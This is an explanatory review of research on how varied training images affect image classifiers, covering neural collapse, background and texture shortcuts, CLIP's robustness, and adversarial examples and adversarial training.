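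The conflict is smaller than it appears, because Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training images, while Hill and colleagues tested their network on images of new people. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) compared training images with new images of the same classes and found that, in many networks, only the training images collapsed. The paper points out that new images could not in practice collapse completely onto the correct points, because a network trained on as few as ten images would then have to contain the information needed to classify every image as well as possible.

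Larger training sets made new images of a class cluster more tightly but made training images cluster less tightly. This would be expected if a network can memorise a few examples but has to learn which differences to ignore when it has many. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a related upper limit on how far the within-class variation in the training data can differ from the true variation. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halve it. It applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, but not to a distribution shift.

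Some researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to new data. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) as finding that it extends to test images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues object that those results don't meet their own definition of collapse, which requires it to occur whatever the size of the training set. The two sides could therefore agree that new images cluster more tightly as the training set grows, but disagree about whether to call this collapse.

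Even representations that seem to have collapsed can retain details. Yang and colleagues paired up the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and gave each pair a single label. Airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one. A network trained on the five merged labels formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. The researchers found these smaller clusters automatically and trained a simple classifier on them. It assigned new images to the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

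The reverse experiment split every class at random into two labels. Partway through training, the representations formed ten clusters that matched the real classes. Once the network had fitted every label, they formed twenty clusters. Wrong labels can therefore make a network separate training images that belong together.

Discarding variation within a class is not always an advantage. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed, but Hui and colleagues found settings in which more collapse went with worse performance when they reused the network's features for another task. The new task may require a difference that was irrelevant to the training labels, such as the difference between airplanes and dogs in the merged network.

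## When varied training images remove shortcuts in object recognition

Researchers can control a shortcut more precisely in photographs of objects than of faces. For example, they can paste a bird in front of a lake or a forest to set how often the background matches the label. These experiments show that varied images help most when they make the shortcut less predictive of the label.

### How reliable a shortcut has to be

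Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and its training photographs show the two equally often. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The network identifies the animal's shape correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the background.

Log-odds measure each cue's strength as the natural logarithm of the probability that the cue is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape. When the cues conflict, the best guess follows the stronger one, so the best guess for a cow on a beach is "camel", at odds of about two to one. The usual loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match the true ones, so a successfully trained network would make this mistake.

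| Training photographs with a matching background | Log-odds of background | Log-odds of shape | Cue that wins a conflict | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy on mismatched photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 | Background | 95% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.20 | Shape | 90% | 90% |

The network in the first row gets every cow on sand wrong, but it would still score higher on an ordinary test set than a network that followed shape (95% versus 90%).

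Shape becomes a better cue than background once the background matches the animal in fewer than 90% of the photographs. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 50 of which already have the wrong background, adding 56 more of cows on sand and camels on grass is enough to cross that threshold. Adding a thousand more views of cows on grass doesn't make background a less reliable cue, because the background is right in all of them. They could help only indirectly, by teaching the network to recognize shape better, and it would then have to get shape right more than 95% of the time.

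This assumes that the network relies on the cues that best predict the label. Real networks also tend to learn simple features, so they may rely on the background even when shape is the more reliable cue.

### Land birds, water birds and the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran an experiment much like the cow example. They used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training images have a background that doesn't match the bird, and the rarest combination of bird and background appears 56 times. They also made versions in which the background matched the bird half the time or always, and one with every bird on a plain grey background.

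They trained the same network, ResNet-50, on each version. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each version, the table shows the network's lowest accuracy on any group of test photographs.

| Training photographs | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
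| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the middle column, accuracy falls as the background becomes a better guide in training, as the cow example suggests. The bottom row is more surprising, because a network trained without any backgrounds did little better on the land and water pictures than one trained with a misleading background in only 5% of cases. Removing the shortcut from the training photographs was therefore much less effective than varying it, probably because the network never had to learn that backgrounds are irrelevant.

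The right-hand column shows that all four networks could recognise the birds. Even the one that failed most often on mismatched photographs got about 94% right once the background was gone. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the network had learned good features of the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

They fixed this by replacing the last layer with one trained on a small set of photographs in which all combinations were equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell by about four percentage points in both cases, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right. The method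 did about as well as one of the best existing alternatives, which requires every training image to be labelled with its group.

This resembles Blauch and colleagues' finding that retraining the readout alone was enough to learn new people's faces. A developer may not need variety throughout an enormous training set. A small varied set at the end of training can give much of the benefit if the developer knows what the shortcut is and the network has already learned a better cue.

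The second condition does not always hold. In another test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label every time, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% right on the worst group. If the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still recover the right answer with high accuracy. If it showed a car or a truck, this worked only if the digit was wrong in some training pictures, though 1% was enough.

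Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They agree that it can raise accuracy on the worst group, but found that the retrained networks were still susceptible to shortcuts. Retraining the last layer reduces the weight of a misleading feature but doesn't remove the feature from the network.

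### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied texture, a shortcut that lies on the object itself. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, ResNet-50 22%, and the other networks between 17% and 43%.

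To make texture useless as a cue, the researchers repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting, chosen at random from a collection of about 79,000. An elephant might then have the brushwork of a seascape, and a teapot that of a portrait. They repainted each photograph only once, so the new set was no larger than the original. After training on it, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. (It had started from weights learned on the original photographs, so it had seen those too.)

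The researchers also confirmed that the repainting had removed most of the information in small patches of texture. They tested networks that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five guesses. These networks scored 70% on ordinary photographs and 10% on repainted ones.

ResNet-50 was less accurate on ordinary photographs after training on the repainted set, classifying 60.2% correctly compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets together narrowed the gap to about 1.5 percentage points, and some further training on ordinary photographs then raised accuracy slightly above the level reached with normal training.

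The network trained on repainted images also recognized objects better under nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and changes of contrast, though not blurring. It had never trained on any of these distortions. The researchers attributed the improvement to the network's reliance on shape, which noise disturbs less than texture. Later measurements by Kirichenko and colleagues make this explanation less certain.

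| Training images | Shape chosen over texture | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Repainted | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

The network trained on both sets did best on corrupted photographs, even though it still usually followed texture. The network that relied most on shape was slightly less accurate on these photographs than the ordinary network, though its accuracy dropped much less from uncorrupted to corrupted photographs. So a greater range of training images may help more than a preference for shape. But the combined set was also twice as large, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the ordinary and repainted sets.

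Retraining the last layer also has limits when the shortcut is texture. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the ordinary network's features and trained a new last layer on repainted images. The resulting network classified images by shape 34% of the time, well short of the 81% from training the whole network.

Researchers now disagree about whether ordinary networks depend on texture in the first place. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that an image with conflicting cues forces a network to choose between them, so it does not measure how much the network needs each one. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured the effect. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, the form of small parts rather than the whole object, but newer designs and training methods made them rely on it much less. The pattern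 also varied by field. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Repainting clearly changed how ResNet-50 resolved conflicts between cues, but it may be wrong to describe the original problem as a general preference for texture.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A network can also fail to recognize a familiar object because it has never seen that object from that angle. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested how much training on more combinations of objects and angles helps when the number of images stays the same.

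They arranged each collection of images as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One collection had photographs of toy vehicles in six categories from six viewpoints, which makes 36 combinations. Another had computer-generated street scenes with five car models from five viewpoints. The researchers reserved one combination in each row and column for testing, then trained networks on different numbers of the rest to identify both category and viewpoint. They always used 70,000 training images for the toys and 3,400 for the cars, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

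Networks that had seen more combinations did substantially better on the reserved ones. They did somewhat worse on new images of combinations from their training set, because they had fewer examples of each and a harder task to learn. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. However, accuracy for category or viewpoint alone did not always rise with each increase in variety.

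Honig and colleagues' objection to the face experiments applies here too, because a larger set of viewpoints is more likely to include one close to the test view. Madan and colleagues therefore ran a version that started with the viewpoints closest to the reserved ones and added increasingly distant ones. Performance on the reserved combinations still improved, which is stronger evidence than the face studies provide that resemblance to the test view is not the whole explanation.

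The researchers also examined individual units in the network's last convolutional layer. A useful unit for recognising a car model should respond strongly to that model and weakly to others (selectivity), and about equally from every angle (invariance). Suppose a unit's average response is 0.8 to its preferred model and 0.2 to the others. Its selectivity is the difference divided by the sum, or 0.6. If its response to the preferred model ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, its invariance is 1 minus that range, or 0.8. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two, or about 0.69. This score and accuracy on the reserved combinations both rose as networks were trained on more combinations. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that variety teaches a network to separate what an object is from how it appears.

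The network's design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on the reserved combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. Doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

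Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied the same question by varying the amount of data separately from its diversity. They trained networks to identify two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, using only some of the possible pairs. Performance on new pairs improved with more colours and shapes and more pairings between them, but not with more images of the same pairs.

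They describe three stages as diversity grows. With little diversity, networks rely on misleading features. With moderate diversity, networks can distinguish an object's properties but do not represent them independently. Networks represent an object as the sum of its properties, with one list of numbers for its colour and another for its shape, only with high diversity.

The last arrangement makes new combinations easy to recognise. Suppose a network represents a red square as (3, 1), a red circle as (1, 3) and a blue circle as (2, 5). Going from red to blue adds (1, 2), whatever the shape, so a blue square must be (4, 3) even if the network has never seen one. Uselis and colleagues prove that when representations have this structure, two combinations for each colour and shape are enough to generalise perfectly to all the others. They do not prove that training on two combinations produces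 the structure, and in their experiments it took much more variety.

They also gave their networks favourable conditions, for example by using the test images to choose the best version of each network, so accuracy would probably be lower in practice. Large existing models, including the image model DINO, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. Even a very large image collection may not cover the combinations. In one with 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occurred, even plausible ones such as "melted apple".

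### What toddlers see

The experiments with grids spread variety evenly, but a child's experience is much less regular. In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) used head-mounted cameras and eye trackers to record what 26 toddlers and their parents saw while they played together with 24 toys. The researchers trained networks to recognise the toys using about 200 minutes of recorded play, then tested the networks on 3,072 clean photographs that showed each toy from 128 viewpoints.

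Networks trained on the toddlers' views did much better than those trained on the parents' views of the same toys in the same room. The toddlers' views of each toy varied more, which may explain the difference, but the toys also looked larger to them. Toys often filled over a fifth of the toddlers' view, while most filled less than a tenth of the parents' view. When the researchers split 10,000 of the toddlers' images equally by toy size, the half with larger toys produced a much better network.

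They then tested variety separately by making three training sets of equal size from another sample of the toddlers' images: one with views as similar as possible, one with views as different as possible, and one chosen at random. The random set worked best, followed by the varied set and then the similar one.

The random set contained many similar views and a smaller number of unusual ones. Bambach and colleagues suggest that similar views help a learner find what is typical of an object, while unusual ones help it generalise. A set chosen for maximum difference may also contain too many odd views and too few ordinary ones. They also say that the toddlers' mixture may be optimal, but three sets are too few to show that. The test photographs showed the same physical toys as the training images, so the experiment concerns new views of a known object, which is closer to learning one face than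 to learning what all cups have in common.

### Why CLIP was so robust

The largest-scale evidence for varied training data comes from CLIP, a method for training networks on images and their captions. OpenAI trained CLIP models on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. On a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP models also did unusually well on sketches, other artistic images and objects in odd positions.

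Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. A model that is better at everything will usually be better on unusual images too, so they measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to many models trained on ImageNet. If models that score 68% on ImageNet typically score 14% on sketches, a model with the same ImageNet score that reaches 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 points.

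The team considered five explanations: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and CLIP's loss, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Networks trained on these photographs with captions were no more robust than networks trained on them with ordinary category labels.

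They also worked in the other direction, starting with about 15 million captioned Flickr images that were known to make CLIP more robust. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it categories using simple word matches in a small share of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of images as the cause. The prompts and the loss also made little or no difference.

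Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause. They have strong evidence that the images mattered but weaker evidence that diversity did, because they compared whole collections that differ in many ways and did not vary diversity alone.

### Were test-like images in the training set?

Training images collected from the web may simply include some like those in the tests. About 3% of the test sketches had a near-copy in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to reproduce CLIP, while almost none had one in ImageNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, about 8 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still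 far above the roughly 14% expected from an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Close resemblance to the test images therefore explained only a small part of the advantage.

But removing the sketches most like those in the test left many other sketches in the training set. A year later, several of the same researchers examined this problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures. At least 6.4% of the images in a set from the earlier study, more than ten million, were still renditions. They then built a training set of 57 million photographs and compared it with sets of the same size that included renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

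| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained only on photographs were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on both. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new kinds of image came from training on those kinds.

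This narrows Fang and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. On unusual photographs, such as objects in odd positions, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the one trained on the full mixture. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But training on varied photographs did not prepare a network for drawings nearly as well as training on drawings did.

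*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports more controlled tests, in which researchers chose which kinds of image CLIP saw for each category. CLIP could handle a new kind of image only if it had trained on several other kinds. But a model that had seen a kind of image for only some categories sometimes did worse on the remaining categories than a model that had never seen that kind of image. One possible reason is that partial coverage creates a new shortcut. If every sketch in the training set shows an animal, the model can learn to treat the sketch style as evidence of an animal, which makes it more likely to misclassify a sketched chair.

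### When more variety does harm

By 2026, there was good evidence that variety can help a network even when the number of images stays the same. It is still hard to tell in advance what kind of variety a task needs, and the wrong kind can make the network perform worse.

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) gives an example from automated driving. Researchers trained models on one, two or three driving environments and tested them on others. With two environments instead of one, accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, while accuracy in the original environment slipped from 100% to 98.3%. In another unfamiliar setting, accuracy was 99.1% with one environment and 94.1% with three. The gains were larger than the losses and came mostly where the model had been weak. (If the additional environments also brought more images, part of the gain may be due to those.)

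A diversity score could help developers assess a dataset before they train on it. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) tested several such scores on altered handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Scores that described only how varied the images or their accompanying records were had little relation to how well the trained networks performed. Scores based on meaning, and one that compares images with a reference set, were more closely related to performance. This fits the cow example, because a score that counts every difference equally gives a new background as much weight as a new breed of cow.

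A clinical expert told Sourget and colleagues that different scanners are the main source of variety among X-rays in practice. But when they added images from a second scanner to the training set, the network learned a shortcut, probably for the same reason as the pneumonia network in the first section. If all the images come from one scanner, the network can't use the scanner to predict who is ill. If there are two and one has mostly scanned sicker patients, the traces it leaves in the image help to predict disease. A developer who adds a scanner must therefore also ensure that the images from both have similar proportions of healthy and sick patients.

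## Whether varied training protects against adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the hardest test of varied training data, because an attacker searches for inputs that the network gets wrong. The kinds of features that networks learn are another reason to expect ordinary variety to fail this test.

### How an attacker finds the right change

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the calculation used to adjust a network's weights during training can also be applied to an image's pixels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss. The usual attack repeats this in small steps and trims any change that exceeds a set limit.

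For small photographs, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker can change all of them at once. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack.

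### Useful features that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence for the idea from the first section that many attacks work by altering faint patterns that really do predict the label.

They define a feature as a number f(x) that a classifier computes from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the attacker can add any small change δ within the limit.

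- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- It is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when the attacker picks the worst δ for every image.

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but it can mislead the model once an attacker makes small changes to the image. To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people.

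1. They gave each training image a target class, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
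|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a target class that depends on the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most surprising, because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people see should call normal dogs cats. The network in that row could get 43.7% right only by using patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also predict the correct class in normal photographs.

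Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of training set, in which only robust features predicted the label. For each target photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two alike. They gave the new image the target's label. Its robust features therefore matched the label, while its other features came from the unrelated photograph. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack.

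This varies the shortcut itself, as the cows on beaches did in the first section, so the right kind of variety in the training data can protect a network. But the researchers needed an already robust network to create that variety, because nobody could have picked out the fragile patterns by eye.

Non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher has constructed adversarial examples that do not use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which a feature counts as useful only if it helps across different ways of training. Even if non-robust features fail that test, they still lower the loss when a network trains on labelled photographs.

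### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show how features can be accurate but fragile. Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart using 10,000 weak features. Each feature averages +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. On its own, a feature is almost worthless, because its sign gives the right class only 51.2% of the time.

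Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03 but cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √10,000, or 100, to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03.

| Change to each feature | Mean of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
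| None | 0.03 | 99.87% |
| 0.06 up or down at random | 0.03 | 99.86% |
| 0.03 towards the wrong class | 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 towards the wrong class | −0.03 | 0.13% |

The attacker has moved each feature by only 6% of its standard deviation, too little to notice in any single feature. Random changes of the same size do almost no harm because they cancel out, so a network can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

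The model also has one strong feature, which equals +1 or −1 and gives the right class 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that used only this feature would be 95% accurate with or without an attack, but ordinary training favours the weak features because using them gives higher accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

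More training examples do not protect a network against adversarial examples. The limits hold even with infinite data, because the weak features do predict the class. More varied examples do not help either if the weak features remain equally predictive in them. For example, if all cats share a faint pattern, training on a thousand new breeds would not teach a network to ignore it.

Variety could help if it made the weak features noisier. Suppose new photographs doubled the standard deviation of these features to 2. Their average would then be right 93.3% of the time, slightly less often than the strong feature. The most accurate classifier would still combine the two kinds of evidence, scoring about 98% on normal cases and 29% under the same attack. The 29% is much better than the original 0.13% but still poor, and a developer could not count on ordinary variety to have this effect.

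Researchers disagree about whether classifying real photographs requires a choice between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification. In the standard collections it examines, nearly identical images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Even if such a classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where one exists but ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier.

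### How much more data robustness needs

In a different model, more data does help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes whose features are noisy but differ clearly on average. A single example is enough to learn a rule with at most 1% error on normal cases. Keeping the error that low under an attack of fixed strength requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so an image with four times as many features would need about twice as many examples. With far fewer examples than this, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack.

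The two models differ on whether more data helps because they assume different attacks. In the model by Schmidt and colleagues, the features have means of magnitude about 1, and the attacker can shift them by at most a quarter, too little to reverse them. The learner only has to estimate the right weights from noisy examples, and with enough examples even simple averaging gives a robust rule. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can shift each weak feature by twice the size of its mean, which reverses it, so even perfect estimates of the weights don't protect against the attack. Photographs probably contain both kinds of feature, and the results from the wrongly labelled images suggest that the reversible kind is common.

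Schmidt and colleagues also used adversarial training to measure the need for data in real image collections. On CIFAR-10, their network learned to resist attacks on its training images almost perfectly. On new images, its clean accuracy was about 87% but its robust accuracy was only 47%. They had more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, and as they trained on more of them, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

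Handwritten digits were much easier. Their pixels are nearly all black or white, so a simple step that pushes each pixel towards one or the other removes most small changes. Adding this step greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. How much data a network needs therefore depends on the images and the network's design as well as the attack.

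*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes another case in which a huge number of examples was not enough. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two nested high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet it would still misclassify some points on the spheres. These were too rare to turn up by chance, but an attacker could search for them.

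### Variation chosen by an opponent

Adversarial training uses the attacker's search to produce training data. For each image x with label y, the training program first looks for the allowed change that raises the loss L the most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The goal is to find the weights that minimise

average over training images of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

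The program repeats the search as the network changes, so it keeps targeting whatever features the network currently relies on. In the example with 10,000 weak features, it would reverse them all, and they would stop predicting the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained this way settles on the strong feature and scores 95% with or without an attack. (The proof needs slightly stronger weak features, with means of at least 0.04.)

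The developer has to specify which changes the opponent may make, but does not have to know which features are fragile, as was necessary with the cows and the grass. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of changes depends on the task. Small changes to pixel values are the standard choice, but researchers have also fooled networks by rotating or shifting images.

When adversarial training works, the mistakes a network still makes are more like those a person would make. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Aleksander Madry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that recognized handwritten digits. They had to allow much larger changes to the images before its accuracy collapsed, and many of those changes made sense to a person. For example, the attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4.

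Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, especially with handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. If adversarial training were simply a better form of variety, it should have improved accuracy with the full sets too. The drop would be expected if adversarial training stops networks from using features that are useful but fragile.

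Ordinary examples can still make adversarial training work better. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have added artificial ones from image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy, up from a previous best of 71%. They also found that more realistic images gave better results. The opponent altered these images during training too, so the gain comes from combining more examples with adversarial training. The study varied the number and quality of the images but did not test variety separately.

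Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps per image in adversarial training, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. Even approaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues. The researchers attribute people's errors to images that no longer matched their original labels, such as a "horse" that no longer looked like one. A perfect score would therefore not be a sensible goal.

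*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% robust accuracy, about 15 percentage points below the human estimate. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The loss of clean accuracy was larger on harder datasets.

| Image collection | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | Average clean accuracy of the ten most robust models |
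|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.0% | 77.9% |

Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the average loss fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points. The ImageNet models also faced a weaker attack, which could change each colour value by only 4 steps instead of 8.

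### Broad collections and varied faces

CLIP's hundreds of millions of varied training images made it unusually robust to natural shifts, but they did not protect it from adversarial examples. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) lists CLIP among the models that such examples can fool. It adds that methods which are very robust to unfamiliar kinds of input can still be "extremely brittle" against targeted attacks. These brief remarks are not a controlled comparison, so varied data may still have made CLIP somewhat harder to fool.

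Attackers can fool face networks too, but the face experiments described earlier were not designed to show whether more varied photographs of each person make this harder. Attacking the 64 networks that Rosemblaum and colleagues trained would be a good test, because some were trained on the same total number of photographs divided differently among people. A stricter test would compare networks trained on photographs from one afternoon with networks trained on photographs from many years, as suggested earlier.

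Going by the weak-feature example, such a test might show that photographs of a person from many days reduce a network's reliance on hair or lighting, but not on a faint pattern that appears in every photograph of that person and in few of anyone else. An attacker could still reverse that pattern.

### Training that imitates infant sight

Changing how images look during training may help more than adding new images. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour or contrast, and their sight improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on photographs altered to imitate this development. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to set the blur, colour and contrast at each point in training. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they broke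 each photograph into patterns of light and dark at different scales and deleted the faintest patterns.

This training made networks much more likely to classify images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary network did so 34% of the time. A network trained on a balanced version did so 83% of the time, but its accuracy was about four percentage points lower.

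It also improved resistance to attacks. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under a standard multi-step attack and from 17% to 40% under a simpler, single-step attack. But these attacks were extremely weak. They could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the usual limit for large photographs. That is a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale used in ordinary image files, so saving the image would round away most of the change. The ordinary network was very fragile, with only 11% accuracy under the multi-step attack, but 39% under such a weak attack is still far from robust.

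When Lu and colleagues imitated one aspect of development at a time, contrast helped most with both shape and attacks. This fits the weak-feature explanation. If the program deletes faint patterns early in training, the network has to start with stronger ones, and it may keep relying on them after the faint ones return. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Another network, shown the same degradations in random order, relied on shape less than the network that followed the human sequence. This suggests that varied image quality alone does not explain the effect on shape. The comparison covered only shape, so it does not show whether the order also affects resistance to attacks.

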